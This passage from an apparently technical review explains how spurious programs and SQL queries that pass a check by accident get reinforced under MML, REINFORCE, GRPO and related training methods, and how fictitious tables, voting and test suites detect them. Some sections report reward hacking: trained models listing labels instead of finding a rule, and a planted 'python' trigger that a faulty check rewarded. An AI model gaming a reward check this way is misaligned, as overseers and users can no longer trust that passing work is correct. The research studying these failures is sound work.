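Both averages use the generator's current probabilities. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Before training, a random generator explores each question's programs and puts those that earn reward into the buffer. The method keeps a record of the sequences it has already explored, so it never tries the same program twice.
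2. During training, it continues this exploration with the current generator.
3. For each update, it draws one program from the buffer according to the current probabilities. It also draws a fresh program from the generator and discards it if the buffer already contains it.
4. It gives the stored program a weight of m, or a fixed minimum α if m is smaller. The fresh program gets the remaining weight.

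The ban on repeats weakens the length effect, because a short spurious program can turn up only once. Liang and colleagues explored 50,000 programs per question on WikiTableQuestions in this way. They also wrote rules that allow some operations only when certain words appear in the question. For example, the random search can count rows only if the question contains "how", "many", "total" or "number". This rule blocks many programs that would return the right number by accident.

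The minimum weight α addresses the other half of the loop by ensuring that the stored programs influence the update even when an untrained generator gives them almost no probability. Liang and colleagues found that both parts were necessary. The table gives average per cent accuracy on development questions over five runs. WikiSQL is a larger collection of simpler table questions.

| Training method | WikiTableQuestions | WikiSQL |
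|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | below 10 | below 10 |
| Equal weight for all stored programs | 36.8 | 70.1 |
| MML on stored programs | 39.7 | 70.7 |
| MAPO | 42.3 | 72.2 |
| MAPO without systematic exploration | below 10 | below 10 |
| MAPO without the minimum weight | below 10 | below 10 |

On the WikiTableQuestions test set, the best single model scored 43.8% and a combination of ten models scored 46.3%. The previous best result was 43.7%, so nearly all of the reported 2.6-point improvement comes from combining models. On WikiSQL, the single model scored 72.6% and the combination 74.9%.

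Liang and colleagues describe equal weighting as prone to spurious programs, and it was the least accurate of the methods that used stored programs. They did not count the spurious programs in the buffer or in the trained parser's output, so the lower accuracy suggests that spurious programs were the cause but doesn't establish it. They also describe MAPO's gradient estimate as unbiased when the minimum weight is not in force, meaning that on average it matches the true gradient of the expected reward. But the expected reward counts a spurious program as a complete success, so an unbiased estimate also reinforces spurious programs.

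MAPO's weighting can favour the correct program once the parser has learned from other questions that "times" usually means multiplication. Early in training, the parser has not learned this, and a spurious program that was found first gets most of the buffer's weight. The minimum weight does not correct this, because it raises the influence of the buffer as a whole.

### How far this applies to pretrained code models

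Unlike Guu and colleagues' untrained parser, a language model already trained on code is much more likely to choose some tokens than others. Once it begins a familiar loop, for example, the next few tokens may be almost certain.

A model's token probabilities can reverse the length effect. Suppose a model gives the tokens of a correct 100-token function a geometric average probability of 0.98, and those of a wrong 20-token function 0.8. The long function then has a probability of about 13%, and the short one about 1%. These numbers are invented, but they show why length alone is a poor guide to what such a model will write first. To find the largest number in a list, for example, a model is more likely to write a loop with a running maximum than to return the last element, though the loop is longer. The loop is still spurious if it starts the maximum at 0, because it fails when every number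 is negative.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the starting models caught up and overtook them as k grew. This also held for code, where a starting model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could. The starting models in the coding experiments had already been instruction-tuned or trained on another model's reasoning. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), researchers still debate whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities. Even so, training of this kind seldom seems to depend on finding a solution that the starting model would produce only once in a million attempts.

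Yue and colleagues treat pass@k as reliable for code because they consider it nearly impossible to pass all the unit tests by guessing. They relied on the tests for code, but for mathematics they also read the reasoning behind correct answers. On the hardest school mathematics problems it could solve, the starting model had produced at least one sound argument for 24 out of 25. But a spurious program need not be a guess. In the CodeARC experiment, 42% of o3-mini's programs that fitted all ten examples disagreed with the hidden function on other inputs. A starting model may therefore find a passing program quickly but take much longer to find a correct one.

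The exploration loop doesn't require a uniform start, and there is evidence of it in pretrained models. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks with several correct solutions that all earn the same reward. Before training, a model with 3 billion parameters solved 73 of 128 held-out Python tasks in more than one way. After reinforcement learning, that number fell to as few as 22. In their mathematical analysis, as a solution becomes rarer, it is less likely to appear among the samples, and its expected contribution to the update shrinks towards zero.

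*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) reports a similar bias in GRPO, which reinforced correct solutions more when the model was already likely to produce them. Adding a reward for unlikeliness to GRPO reversed the pattern. All the competing solutions in these experiments passed as correct, so the results concern the loop itself and not spurious programs. Still, a spurious program should benefit in the same way if it passes every test and the model is likely to produce it early in training.

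Some methods for training language models also store successful solutions. *RLEP* (2025) collects solutions with verified answers from an earlier training run and mixes some of them into each new group of samples. *ExGRPO* (2025) warns of a "snowball effect" when stored solutions have correct answers but flawed reasoning, because repeated training on them can entrench the flaw.

d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of each distinct verified solution and train on all of them equally, which improved both accuracy and variety on their tasks. Their checks recognise correct solutions reliably. With a leaky set of tests, the same method would give a wrong program that passed once as much practice as a correct one. It would give no practice at all to a correct program that the model had never written, since, as they note, replay keeps only what sampling finds.

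## How policy updates strengthen spurious programs

Finding the correct program does not guarantee training will favour it. Even if the search were perfect and every possible program entered each update with its exact probability, a spurious program that started out more probable than the correct one would still receive most of the update. Guu and colleagues showed this by writing the updates of reinforcement learning and maximum marginal likelihood (MML) in a common form.

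### Two objectives with one form of gradient

For a single task, let p(z) be the probability that the generator writes program z, and R(z) its reward, as before. The expected reward is

G = Σ R(z) p(z)

where the sum covers all programs. Since consistent programs earn 1 and the rest earn 0, G is also the total probability of the consistent programs, which is the quantity that MML uses. The two methods differ only in how they combine tasks. Reinforcement learning maximises the sum of G over all tasks, while MML maximises the sum of log G.

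The logarithm makes the MML objective give more weight to tasks that the generator nearly always fails. Raising G from 0.001 to 0.002 on one task increases the reinforcement learning objective by 0.001 and the MML objective by 0.69. Raising G from 0.500 to 0.501 increases them by 0.001 and 0.002, respectively. Neither objective depends on how G is split among a task's consistent programs.

Training moves the generator's parameters along the gradient, the direction in which the objective rises fastest. The gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, which gives

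∇G = Σ p(z) R(z) ∇log p(z)

∇log G = Σ [p(z) / G] R(z) ∇log p(z)

Both have the form Σ q(z) R(z) ∇log p(z). A step along ∇log p(z) makes program z more probable, and the gradient weight q(z) determines how much of the update goes to that program. For a rewarded program, the weights are

- q_RL(z) = p(z) for reinforcement learning
- q_MML(z) = p(z) / G for MML.

Dividing by G gives each task a total weight of 1, however rarely the generator passes it. Within a task, the division doesn't change the relative weights of the rewarded programs, because all of them are scaled by the same factor. If a spurious program is 100 times as probable as the correct one, it gets about 99% of the weight under either method. *Policy Shaping and Generalized Update Equations for Semantic Parsing from Denotations* considers these two methods alongside a third, maximum margin reward, which is even more extreme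 because it uses only the highest-scoring rewarded program as its target.

### A worked example

Suppose a spurious program has probability 0.1 and the correct program 0.001. Programs that earn no reward share the remaining 0.899. Each program has its own logit, a raw score, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

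The gradient of the expected reward with respect to a rewarded program's logit is then p(z) × (1 − G), where G is 0.101. The MML gradient is this expression divided by G, which equals q_MML(z) − p(z). The table also includes a smoothed update that Guu and colleagues proposed as a remedy, at two settings of its parameter β.

| Update | Spurious program | Correct program | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
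| Expected reward | 0.0899 | 0.0009 | 100 to 1 |
| MML | 0.89 | 0.0089 | 100 to 1 |
| Smoothed, β = 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Smoothed, β = 0 | 0.4 | 0.499 | 0.8 to 1 |

Under the expected reward and MML, the logits of both the spurious and the correct program rise, but the correct program can still become less probable. A program gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average over all programs. Suppose there are 899 failing programs, each with a probability of 0.001. For the expected reward, the average gradient is then about 0.0089, nearly all of it from the spurious program, while the correct program's gradient is only 0.0009. The correct program therefore loses probability, even though the search found it and it earned full reward.

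If training follows the exact gradient in tiny steps until the generator passes the task 99% of the time, the correct program's probability falls from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 90,000. MML follows the same path faster. A higher learning rate would not help either, because it enlarges both pushes equally. Guu and colleagues warn that the large steps towards the spurious program could make training diverge.

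d'Aliberti and colleagues analyse the same kind of model, in which each solution has its own logit and training takes infinitesimal steps. They conclude that if one accepted solution starts with a strict lead over the others, it ends up with all the probability. The reward doesn't require this outcome, since any mixture of accepted solutions would score equally well. It comes from updates that depend on current probabilities.

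Using a different algorithm from the same family would not change which program wins. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that several popular algorithms maximise an increasing function of G. The function is G itself for REINFORCE, close to log G for rejection sampling (training only on the accepted samples), and close to the arcsine of √G for GRPO. They point out that all these choices pose the same optimisation problem when there is only one question, so differences can appear only when there are several.

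### Giving every rewarded program an equal push

Guu and colleagues wanted an update that they call meritocratic, in which any program that earns reward gets a roughly equal push. They raise the MML weights to a power β between 0 and 1 and rescale them to add up to 1:

q_β(z) = q_MML(z)^β / Σ q_MML(z′)^β

where the sum covers the rewarded programs. At β = 1 this is ordinary MML, and at β = 0 every rewarded program has the same weight. In the worked example, each of the two rewarded programs gets a weight of 1/2. Subtracting their current probabilities leaves 0.4 for the spurious program and 0.499 for the correct one, so the correct program starts to catch up.

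But β = 0 does not identify the correct program. If training continues on this task alone, both programs settle at a probability of 1/2, so the generator is wrong half the time. Guu and colleagues note that with an exhaustive search, this setting would amount to supervised learning with all the rewarded programs as targets. With 1,600 rewarded programs, of which four are correct, the correct ones would together receive 0.25% of the weight. In practice, a beam of 32 can supply at most 32 programs, so the correct programs' share depends on which programs the search finds.

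Equal weights can do harm once the generator has learned to favour the correct program. Suppose it already gives that program 90% of the rewarded probability and divides the rest among nine spurious ones. MML would give the correct program 90% of the weight, while β = 0 would give it 10%. Guu and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a low β, when the generator's preferences are unreliable, and raising it towards 1 during training.

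Newer methods for language models use the same uniform weights, but to keep a variety of correct solutions. In d'Aliberti and colleagues' analysis, replaying k stored solutions equally gives each one a push proportional to 1/k − p. For two solutions, this is the β = 0 update in the table. They prove that no stored solution can fade away as long as the store stays fixed and the replay continues. The proof would also apply to a stored spurious program.

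Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, add a penalty to GRPO that pushes the accepted answers towards equal probability. One of their arguments for this is that if a change in conditions can disable up to s of m accepted answers, a uniform distribution keeps the largest guaranteed share of probability on answers that still work, (m − s)/m. This applies to spurious programs, which are accepted answers that stop working when the inputs change. But the guaranteed share is small when most accepted programs are spurious, and is only 0.25% if 1,596 of 1,600 are.

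### Results in three small worlds

Guu and colleagues tested the update together with their randomized beam search, a combination they call RANDOMER, on the same three worlds as before. They trained each model with five random seeds and, for the main comparison, reported results from the seed and settings with the best validation accuracy. The table again gives the percentage of test examples in which the model reached the right final state after five instructions.

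| System | Alchemy | Tangrams | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous best system | 52.3 | 27.6 | 14.7 |
| REINFORCE | 44.6 | 37.3 | 33.9 |
| MML with beam search | 47.3 | 32.2 | 32.5 |
| RANDOMER | 52.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 |

RANDOMER's clearest gain was on Scene, where it beat REINFORCE by 12.3 points and MML by 13.7. On Tangrams it was no better than REINFORCE. Guu and colleagues suggest that REINFORCE did well there because Tangrams programs can refer to objects only by position. Scene programs can also refer to people by their shirts and hats, so there are many more ways for an incorrect program to select the right person.

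The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of β, however. The best settings for Alchemy and Tangrams had β = 1, the ordinary MML weights, so the gains over MML in those worlds must come from the search. The Scene system used β = 0, but it also received the current contents of the program's stack, including the people selected so far, instead of the last four tokens. With MML weights, this change of input alone raised median accuracy on Scene from 33.5% to 43.1%.

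A separate experiment held the search and the input fixed and varied only the weights. These figures are medians over five seeds.

| Gradient weights | Alchemy | Tangrams | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| q_RL | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| q_MML (β = 1) | 48.3 | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| β = 0.25 | 48.9 | 29.0 | 29.7 |
| β = 0 | 46.3 | 23.5 | 42.4 |

Equal weights raised accuracy on Scene from 33.5% to 42.4% but lowered it on Tangrams from 34.3% to 23.5%. These results give limited support to the idea that equal weights help most when many spurious programs compete. On Scene, β = 0.25 did worse than either extreme, which a simple explanation based on head starts does not predict. On Alchemy, β made little difference to the final accuracy, though β = 0 reached 60% on the validation examples in half the time β = 1 took.

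REINFORCE did better in the main comparison than the near-zero scores for q_RL would suggest, but that version wasn't really using q_RL. REINFORCE had made no progress until Guu and colleagues forced it to make some random choices, which also made its weights more even. With the true q_RL weights, a task that the generator passes once in 10,000 attempts has a total weight of 0.0001, and an untrained parser faces many such tasks.

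On the training example with the man in the purple shirt, the parser trained with ordinary MML gave 88.7% of its probability to one spurious program, while the parser trained with RANDOMER, with β = 0, spread its probability over several rewarded programs. The RANDOMER parser's most probable program, at 12.2%, was correct, and its most probable spurious program had about 6%.

The MML parser still had the higher expected reward on this example, because it put nearly all its probability on a single rewarded program. Choosing between the two parsers by training reward on this example would have favored the wrong one. On test examples, the MML parser referred to people only by position, while RANDOMER also referred to them by their shirts and hats. The two parsers differed in both search and weights, so the example cannot show how much β contributed.

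### Why other tasks can correct the mistake

The worked example has only one task, but a real parser learns from thousands at once. Guu and colleagues point out that this helps to separate correct programs from spurious ones. When an instruction mentions a yellow hat, a program that looks for a yellow hat always works, while one that looks for a red shirt works only if the man happens to be wearing one. Across many tasks, the updates from correct programs push the parser in the same direction, while those from spurious programs may cancel out.

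Suppose the generator interprets "the man in the yellow hat" with the same probabilities in every scene. It looks for a red shirt with probability 0.1 and a yellow hat with probability 0.001, and its other interpretations always fail. The man wears a yellow hat in all ten training scenes and also wears a red shirt in three of them. With perfect search, adding the gradients over the ten scenes gives the following pushes in the first update.

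| Update | Red shirt | Yellow hat |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| MML | 1.97 | 7.02 |
| Smoothed, β = 0 | 0.50 | 8.49 |

The yellow-hat program works in all ten scenes, but training on expected reward strengthens the red-shirt program about 28 times as much. MML strengthens the yellow-hat program more, even though it still favours the red-shirt program by 100 to 1 in each of the three ambiguous scenes. The reversal comes from the other seven scenes, each of which the generator passes with a probability of only 0.001. MML divides by that probability, which gives the yellow-hat program nearly the full weight of 1 in each of those scenes.

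This is a strong reason to prefer MML to the expected reward, though looking at a single task does not reveal it. But the benefit depends on finding the yellow-hat program in those seven scenes, and a generator that draws 32 programs per scene would find it in only about 3% of attempts. When the generator does not find the program, the seven scenes provide no positive push.

In this example, the first MML update favours looking for a red shirt if that works in six or more of the ten scenes. Longer training could still correct the error, because a generator that always looks for a yellow hat passes every scene. All three updates need at least one scene that separates the two interpretations, and a generator that applies what it learns in one scene to the others. A large enough model could learn a different spurious program for each scene, pass all ten and never learn what the phrase means.

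### When one wrong rule fits many tasks

The vote is unreliable when a spurious pattern is as regular as the correct one. For example, if nearly everyone in a database died in the town where they were born, the program that looks up the place of birth gets almost as many votes as the one that looks up the place of death. The same problem arises with the medal tables if the top-ranked country usually wins the most silver.

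Spurious programs that look different can also share a regular pattern. In Scene, the position of the right person changes from one example to the next, so the number that picks out that person changes too. But every program that picks the person by position uses the same operation, so updates can strengthen that operation across the whole training set. This may be why the MML parser came to refer to people only by position, although Guu and colleagues do not test this explanation.

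The same mistake can also pass the tests for many programming exercises. For example, if test writers rarely include all-negative lists, programs that start a running maximum at 0 will often pass. Each pass makes the model more likely to start from 0 in the next exercise.

Gupta and Joshi describe a stronger case from a benchmark in which models are supposed to infer a general logical rule from examples. The reward depended only on the predicted labels, and models trained on it learned to list the labels instead of finding a rule. One model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. This is closer to copying answers than to succeeding by accident, but it affects training similarly because one wrong strategy is rewarded on many tasks.

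They also tested a deliberately faulty check on arithmetic tasks. When the check rewarded wrong answers that contained the trigger "python", correct first attempts fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean reward. With a different trigger that worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit the fault. The damage depended on how often the model used the trigger at the start and how much advantage it gained from it. Similarly, a spurious pattern must be common at the start and succeed regularly to win the vote.

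### The same problem in GRPO

In GRPO, a program's advantage, which scales its push, is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) writes the standard deviation with the full group size in the denominator, and for groups of eight that convention gives these advantages:

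| Group | Average reward | Each accepted program | Each failing program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, 2 spurious, 4 failing | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 spurious, 6 failing | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 spurious, 7 failing | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 8 accepted, correct or spurious | 1 | 0 | none |

In the group with two correct and two spurious programs, all four get the same advantage, so half of the positive signal goes to the spurious ones. When the correct programs are missing, the advantage of each spurious program rises from 1 to 1.73, because GRPO gives more weight to successes that are rarer in the group. This is reasonable if the test is reliable, but it also means that a program that passed by accident is reinforced more strongly. Experiments with leaky unit tests have measured how often false positives are the only rewarded programs in a group.

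When all eight programs sampled for a task pass, the reward gives no signal. This is harmless if the programs are correct. But if all eight are spurious, or seven are spurious and one is correct, nothing in the group discourages the spurious ones. The task then stops contributing to training unless a later sample fails.

A spurious program that starts out more probable than the correct one keeps its head start even when all accepted programs in a group receive the same advantage. Lochab and colleagues show that an accepted answer's expected contribution to the update is proportional to its current probability, because more probable answers appear in more samples. If the spurious program has probability 0.1 and the correct one 0.001, as in the first worked example, about 57% of groups of eight would contain the spurious program but not the correct one, and only 0.8% would contain the correct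 program at all.

A small simulation with three accepted outputs confirmed the effect, with GRPO moving probability towards the output that started with the highest probability. When all the outputs started equal, one still came out ahead because of random differences in sampling. A correct program that started with the same probability as a single spurious program would therefore have a fair chance, but could still lose through unlucky sampling.

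*Rewarding the Unlikely* suggests that training may also fail to reinforce rare solutions when they do appear. Its experiments used formal proofs, which a computer can check without accepting spurious ones. For 800 problems, the researchers compared the probability of each sampled proof before and after GRPO training. The least probable correct proofs in a group almost never became more probable. The researchers attribute this to the optimiser, since GRPO's formula does not favour probable proofs.

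Repeating the update on the same batch reduced this bias. GRPO stops raising a solution's probability once it has risen by a set proportion, so the later steps mainly raise the probability of rarer solutions. Repeating the update should also help a rare correct program compete with a common spurious one when the model writes both in the same group.

GRPO's behaviour across tasks lies between that of the expected reward and that of MML. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference as a factor that depends only on a task's pass rate G. With large groups, the factor is 1 for the expected reward, 1/√(G(1 − G)) for GRPO and 1/G for MML. In the ten scenes with the yellow hat, GRPO's factor pushes the red shirt by 0.87 and the yellow hat by 0.23. The red shirt's lead is much smaller than under the expected reward, but the first update still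 favours it.

Tajwar and colleagues propose MaxRL, which applies the MML factor to language models. It divides the summed gradient of the accepted samples by the number of accepted samples, whereas REINFORCE divides by the number of all samples. MaxRL approaches MML as the number of samples grows. In their tests with two language models, it matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks. MaxRL should also strengthen the vote across tasks.

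The same factor is a drawback when the check accepts spurious programs. On a task that the model passes once in 1,000 attempts, the factor is 1,000 for MML, about 32 for GRPO and 1 for the expected reward. If the only passing program is spurious, MML therefore strengthens it the most.

Sampling more programs may not undo one program's early lead over the others. When d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters using either GRPO, MaxRL or a variant of GRPO, the variety of correct solutions fell in 14 of 15 comparisons. They then gave a smaller model 50% more samples, either in larger groups or in a longer training run. Averaged over five kinds of task, the chance that two correct answers used different solutions was 0.004 in the standard run, 0.008 with larger groups and 0.013 with longer training. Replaying stored solutions equally often raised it to 0.376.

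## Detecting spurious programs by running them on other inputs

Running a spurious program on a valid input where its output is wrong exposes it, as happened with the changed table of the athlete's results. The difficulty is finding such an input and working out the right output for it. The spurious program and the correct one give the same output on many inputs.

### Making fictitious tables

Pasupat and Liang made that table, and others like it for every question, by filling each column with values sampled from the original column. Values could repeat in the new column only if the original column contained repeats. Any value that the question mentioned had to appear in the new table, because a question about first places, for example, means little if nobody came first.

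They grouped each question's consistent programs by their outputs on 30 such tables, which gave the average of 1,237 groups mentioned earlier. To check whether 30 tables were enough, they repeated the grouping with 300, and only 5% of the programs split off from their original group.

Grouping doesn't show which programs are correct, so someone has to answer the question on the new tables. Doing this on all 30 tables for all 14,152 training questions would take more than 420,000 answers, so Pasupat and Liang limited themselves to five tables per question.

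### Choosing which tables to ask about

A table is worth asking about if the groups give many different answers on it. Suppose there are N groups, all equally likely to be the correct one, and n_t of them give the answer t on the new table. If people report that t is right, n_t groups survive, which leaves an uncertainty of log₂ n_t bits. This happens with probability n_t/N. The expected remaining uncertainty is therefore

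H = (1/N) Σ n_t log₂ n_t

where the sum covers all the different answers. Pasupat and Liang choose the tables with the smallest H, which is the same as maximising the expected information gain, log₂ N − H. With eight groups, for example, a single new table could split them in these ways:

| How many groups share each answer | Remaining uncertainty (bits) | Information gained (bits) |
|---|---|---|
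| 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 4, 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5, 1, 1, 1 | 1.45 | 1.55 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 2 |

If all eight groups give the same answer on a table, asking people about it wastes money. The split into four pairs is the best of these because only two groups remain whatever the answer is.

For several tables, t stands for the combination of answers. A second table adds nothing if it splits the groups into the same two halves as the first, but it can leave four pairs if it splits them differently, so the tables have to be chosen together. Pasupat and Liang tried all 142,506 possible sets of five from the 30 tables for each question.

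If a question has five possible answers, as the venue question does, separating 1,237 groups takes at least five tables. Four tables allow at most 625 combinations of answers, while five allow up to 3,125.

### How much the answers removed

Pasupat and Liang first tested the method with perfect answers. For 252 questions they had a hand-written program, and they used its outputs on the five chosen tables as the right answers. This removed 98.3% of the spurious programs. Choosing the tables by information gain also narrowed the groups down further than choosing them at random:

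| Groups left after five tables | Chosen tables | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| One | 32.7% of questions | 22.6% |
| At most three | 51.3% | 36.5% |

When several groups remained, usually one was large and the others were small and contained unusual programs, such as the one that subtracts 1 from the year in the last row.

Removing 98.3% of the spurious programs would make a large difference to training. Suppose a question has 3,000 correct programs and 20,000 spurious ones. If every rewarded program had the same gradient weight, the correct programs would receive 13% of the total weight before pruning and about 90% after it. Questions with few correct programs would benefit much less.

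Real answers were less reliable. Pasupat and Liang asked crowd workers to answer the questions on the fictitious tables and kept the 177 questions for which at least two workers agreed about the original table. For 11.3% of these questions, the answers ruled out every program. For another 9%, they ruled out the correct group but left some spurious programs. For the remaining questions, the answers removed 92.1% of the spurious programs.

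The method therefore lost the correct program for about one question in five. A question that loses every program can't be used for training, but the 9% left with only wrong programs are worse, because a parser would learn from those programs. Some workers made mistakes. Others interpreted the question differently on the new table or were given impossible data, such as a person who died before being born. Redrawing each column separately easily produces such a row.

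Pasupat and Liang also tried a more lenient rule that keeps a program even if its answer differs from the workers' answer on one of the five tables. This rule ruled out every program for only 3% of the questions, but it removed only 78% of the spurious programs.

All these figures measure pruning. Pasupat and Liang expected the pruned sets to be a better training signal, but they did not train a parser on them, so the experiment does not show how much the extra answers would improve a parser's accuracy.

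### Voting instead of asking people

Lee and colleagues avoid the cost of new answers by letting the programs vote. They assume that correct programs agree with one another on new inputs, while spurious programs deviate. For each training example, their method works as follows:

1. The parser searches for programs and keeps those that give the required output.
2. The method runs each of these programs on n other inputs, taken from other training examples, and records the outputs as a list.
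3. For each input, it finds the most common output. These outputs together form the majority list.
4. It scores each program by the share of its outputs that match the majority list, and discards programs that score below a threshold.

They tested this on two data sets, WikiTableQuestions and Natural Language Visual Reasoning (NLVR). NLVR contains statements such as "There is a blue square" about images of coloured shapes. Each program outputs true or false, and the parser keeps a program only if it is right on all four images that come with the statement.

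For NLVR, Lee and colleagues took the new images from the 20 training statements most similar in wording, which usually gave 80 images. They reasoned that these images would separate the programs better than random ones, because a picture without blue objects does little to distinguish programs that look for blue squares.

Table programs are harder to run on other tables because they refer to columns by name. The method therefore replaces the column names and values in each program with ones from the new table. For example, a program that counts the teams with more than 100 wins might become one that counts the nations with more than two silver medals. The method makes the same replacements in every program for that question, which preserves the differences between the programs. The new programs usually have nothing to do with the original question, but the method only compares them with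 one another.

A table question can have many answers, so the most common one may have few votes. For WikiTableQuestions, Lee and colleagues therefore used a softer vote, in which a program gets points for every other program that gives the same output.

The gains were modest. In the table below, the NLVR figures are the percentage of test statements for which the program was right on all four images, and the WikiTableQuestions figures are the percentage of correct answers.

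| Parser | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| NLVR | 74.0 | 75.2 |
| NLVR, with a reward for treating related statements consistently | 72.5 | 73.7 |
| WikiTableQuestions | 44.4 | 44.8 |

The NLVR gains were statistically significant. On WikiTableQuestions, accuracy on the development questions stayed at 43.2%. The filtered parser had also trained for five more passes than the unfiltered one, which could explain part of the 0.4-point gain.

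The NLVR result also depended on the weight of each program's vote. Lee and colleagues used a hand-made list to link words in the statement to operations, and gave more weight to programs that contained those operations. With equal votes, the filter did as well as the weighted vote on the development statements, but reached 74.1% on the test statements, almost the same as no filter. When they weighted the votes by the parser's own probabilities, the result fell to 72.5%. They suspect that this gave extra votes to spurious programs that the parser already favoured, as happens in the exploration loop.

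### Do spurious programs disagree with one another?

Correct programs can win the vote even when they are a minority. Suppose 20 of 100 programs are correct and the other 80 independently return true or false at random. The correct output then gets about 60 votes on each input. But if 60 of the 80 share the same mistake, their output wins whenever that mistake changes it. The method therefore requires spurious programs to produce different outputs from one another as well as from the correct programs.

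Lee and colleagues checked this by hand-labelling the programs for 30 NLVR training statements. Correct programs scored 0.997 on average, and spurious ones scored 0.899. With 80 images, the average spurious program would agree with the majority on about 72, while an unrelated program that guessed would agree on about 40. The spurious programs in this sample were mostly close to correct, perhaps because they had already given the right answers on four images.

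The high score for correct programs is good news for the method, because it means that the majority was usually right. But a threshold of 0.8, which worked best in training, catches only spurious programs that deviate on more than a fifth of the images:

| Threshold | Spurious programs removed | Removed programs that were spurious |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40.0% | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | 57.8% | 99.6% |
| 1.0 | 82.0% | 99.4% |

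A threshold of 1.0 made the trained parser worse, even though it looks clearly better in this table. The labelled programs came from the last search of the training run, when the parser was already good. Lee and colleagues suggest that a strict threshold removes too many correct programs early in training, when the parser's candidates are poorer, which hampers its later searches.

The majority can be wrong, as their failure case shows. The statement was "There are 2 black blocks", and the winning program checked for at least two black objects instead of exactly two. Another program checked only whether the boxes contained any object, and it also scored 1.0, so the majority output must have been "true" on practically every image. The program that counted exactly two black objects scored 0.62, so the filter removed it but kept the one that checked for any object.

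### Test suites for database queries

Detection is much easier for SQL, the standard language for querying databases, because data sets for translating questions into SQL usually include a reference query for each question. Running the reference query on any new database gives the right output, so crowd workers and voting are unnecessary.

Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, used this to build a stricter test for Spider, a widely used benchmark. One of their examples asks for people who are at least 34 years old and have "Alice" in their names. If everyone in the database is over 34, a query that ignores age returns the right rows. To expose such mistakes, they need databases that make every part of the reference query matter:

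1. They make "neighbour" queries by changing one thing in the reference query. For example, they replace ≥ with >, change 34 to 33, swap a column name or drop a condition. An average reference query has 94 neighbours.
2. They generate 1,000 random databases with the same tables and columns. They include the values in the reference query and close variants, such as people aged 34 and 35.
3. They go through the databases one by one and keep a database only if it separates the reference query from a neighbour that no earlier database has caught.

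They change only one thing at a time because two changes can cancel out. For example, changing "more than 34" to "at least 35" alters both the comparison and the number, but the meaning stays the same for whole numbers.

The original databases missed 5% of the neighbours, while the random databases caught more than 99%. Most of the remaining neighbours meant the same as the reference query. One exception selected dogs whose age was at most the average, instead of below it, so its results would differ from the reference query's only if a database contained a dog of exactly average age. The final test suites averaged 42 databases per question.

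Zhong and colleagues then tested queries from 21 systems. On average, 6.5% of all the queries, counting those that had failed outright in the total, were wrong but passed on the original database. The figure rose from 3.6% for easy questions to 11.0% for the hardest.

Testing on random databases can also lead to rejecting a query that most people would accept. If a database records both the scores and the winner of each basketball game, a query can find the winner from either. But a random database may contain a game in which the winner has the lower score, which is impossible in the same way as the person who died before being born, and queries that use different columns would then return different winners.

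Zhong and colleagues designed the suites to evaluate finished systems, and warned that the suites might stop being reliable once researchers optimise against them. They also noted that a single random database per question would have given the same results as the full suite on all 21 systems, and suggested that a single database might be good enough for training.

### Rewarded queries in text-to-SQL training

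By 2025, several groups were training text-to-SQL models by reinforcement learning with rewards computed on the original database alone. In *ReEx-SQL* (2025), for instance, part of the reward is one point if the query runs and another if its result matches the reference result. *Reinforcing Code Generation* (2025) acknowledges that such a reward can produce logically flawed queries that return the right answer.

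In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu and Choi (2026) measured how often spurious queries earned a reward while they trained Kimi-K2.6, a large open-weight model. They passed the rewarded queries to VeriEQL, a tool that looks for a small database on which two queries give different results. Over 300 training steps, the tool refuted between 28.8% and 38.4% of the rewarded queries, averaging 32.8%. The rate did not fall as the model improved.

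In one example, the question required the average value of a customer's orders, but the model's query averaged the prices of the individual items. The query still returned the correct answer because each of that customer's orders contained a single item.

The 32.8% is an estimate. The tool checks only databases with at most two rows per table, so it misses mistakes that show up only in larger ones, and it leaves some queries undecided. It also treats every column as either a whole number or text, and its small databases may break rules that real data follow, so some of the refuted queries may be acceptable in practice.

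Rates from other models and other checks vary widely. Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*, provide most of the figures for comparison:

| Queries accepted on the original database | Stricter check | Share that failed it |
|---|---|---|
| Eight published systems on Spider | Test suites | 8.1% to 14.9% |
| Small models with 3.35 billion parameters on Spider | Test suites | 18% to 28% |
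| The same small models in training, on questions about a shop | Altered copies of the database | 5% to 8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 in training | VeriEQL | 28.8% to 38.4% |

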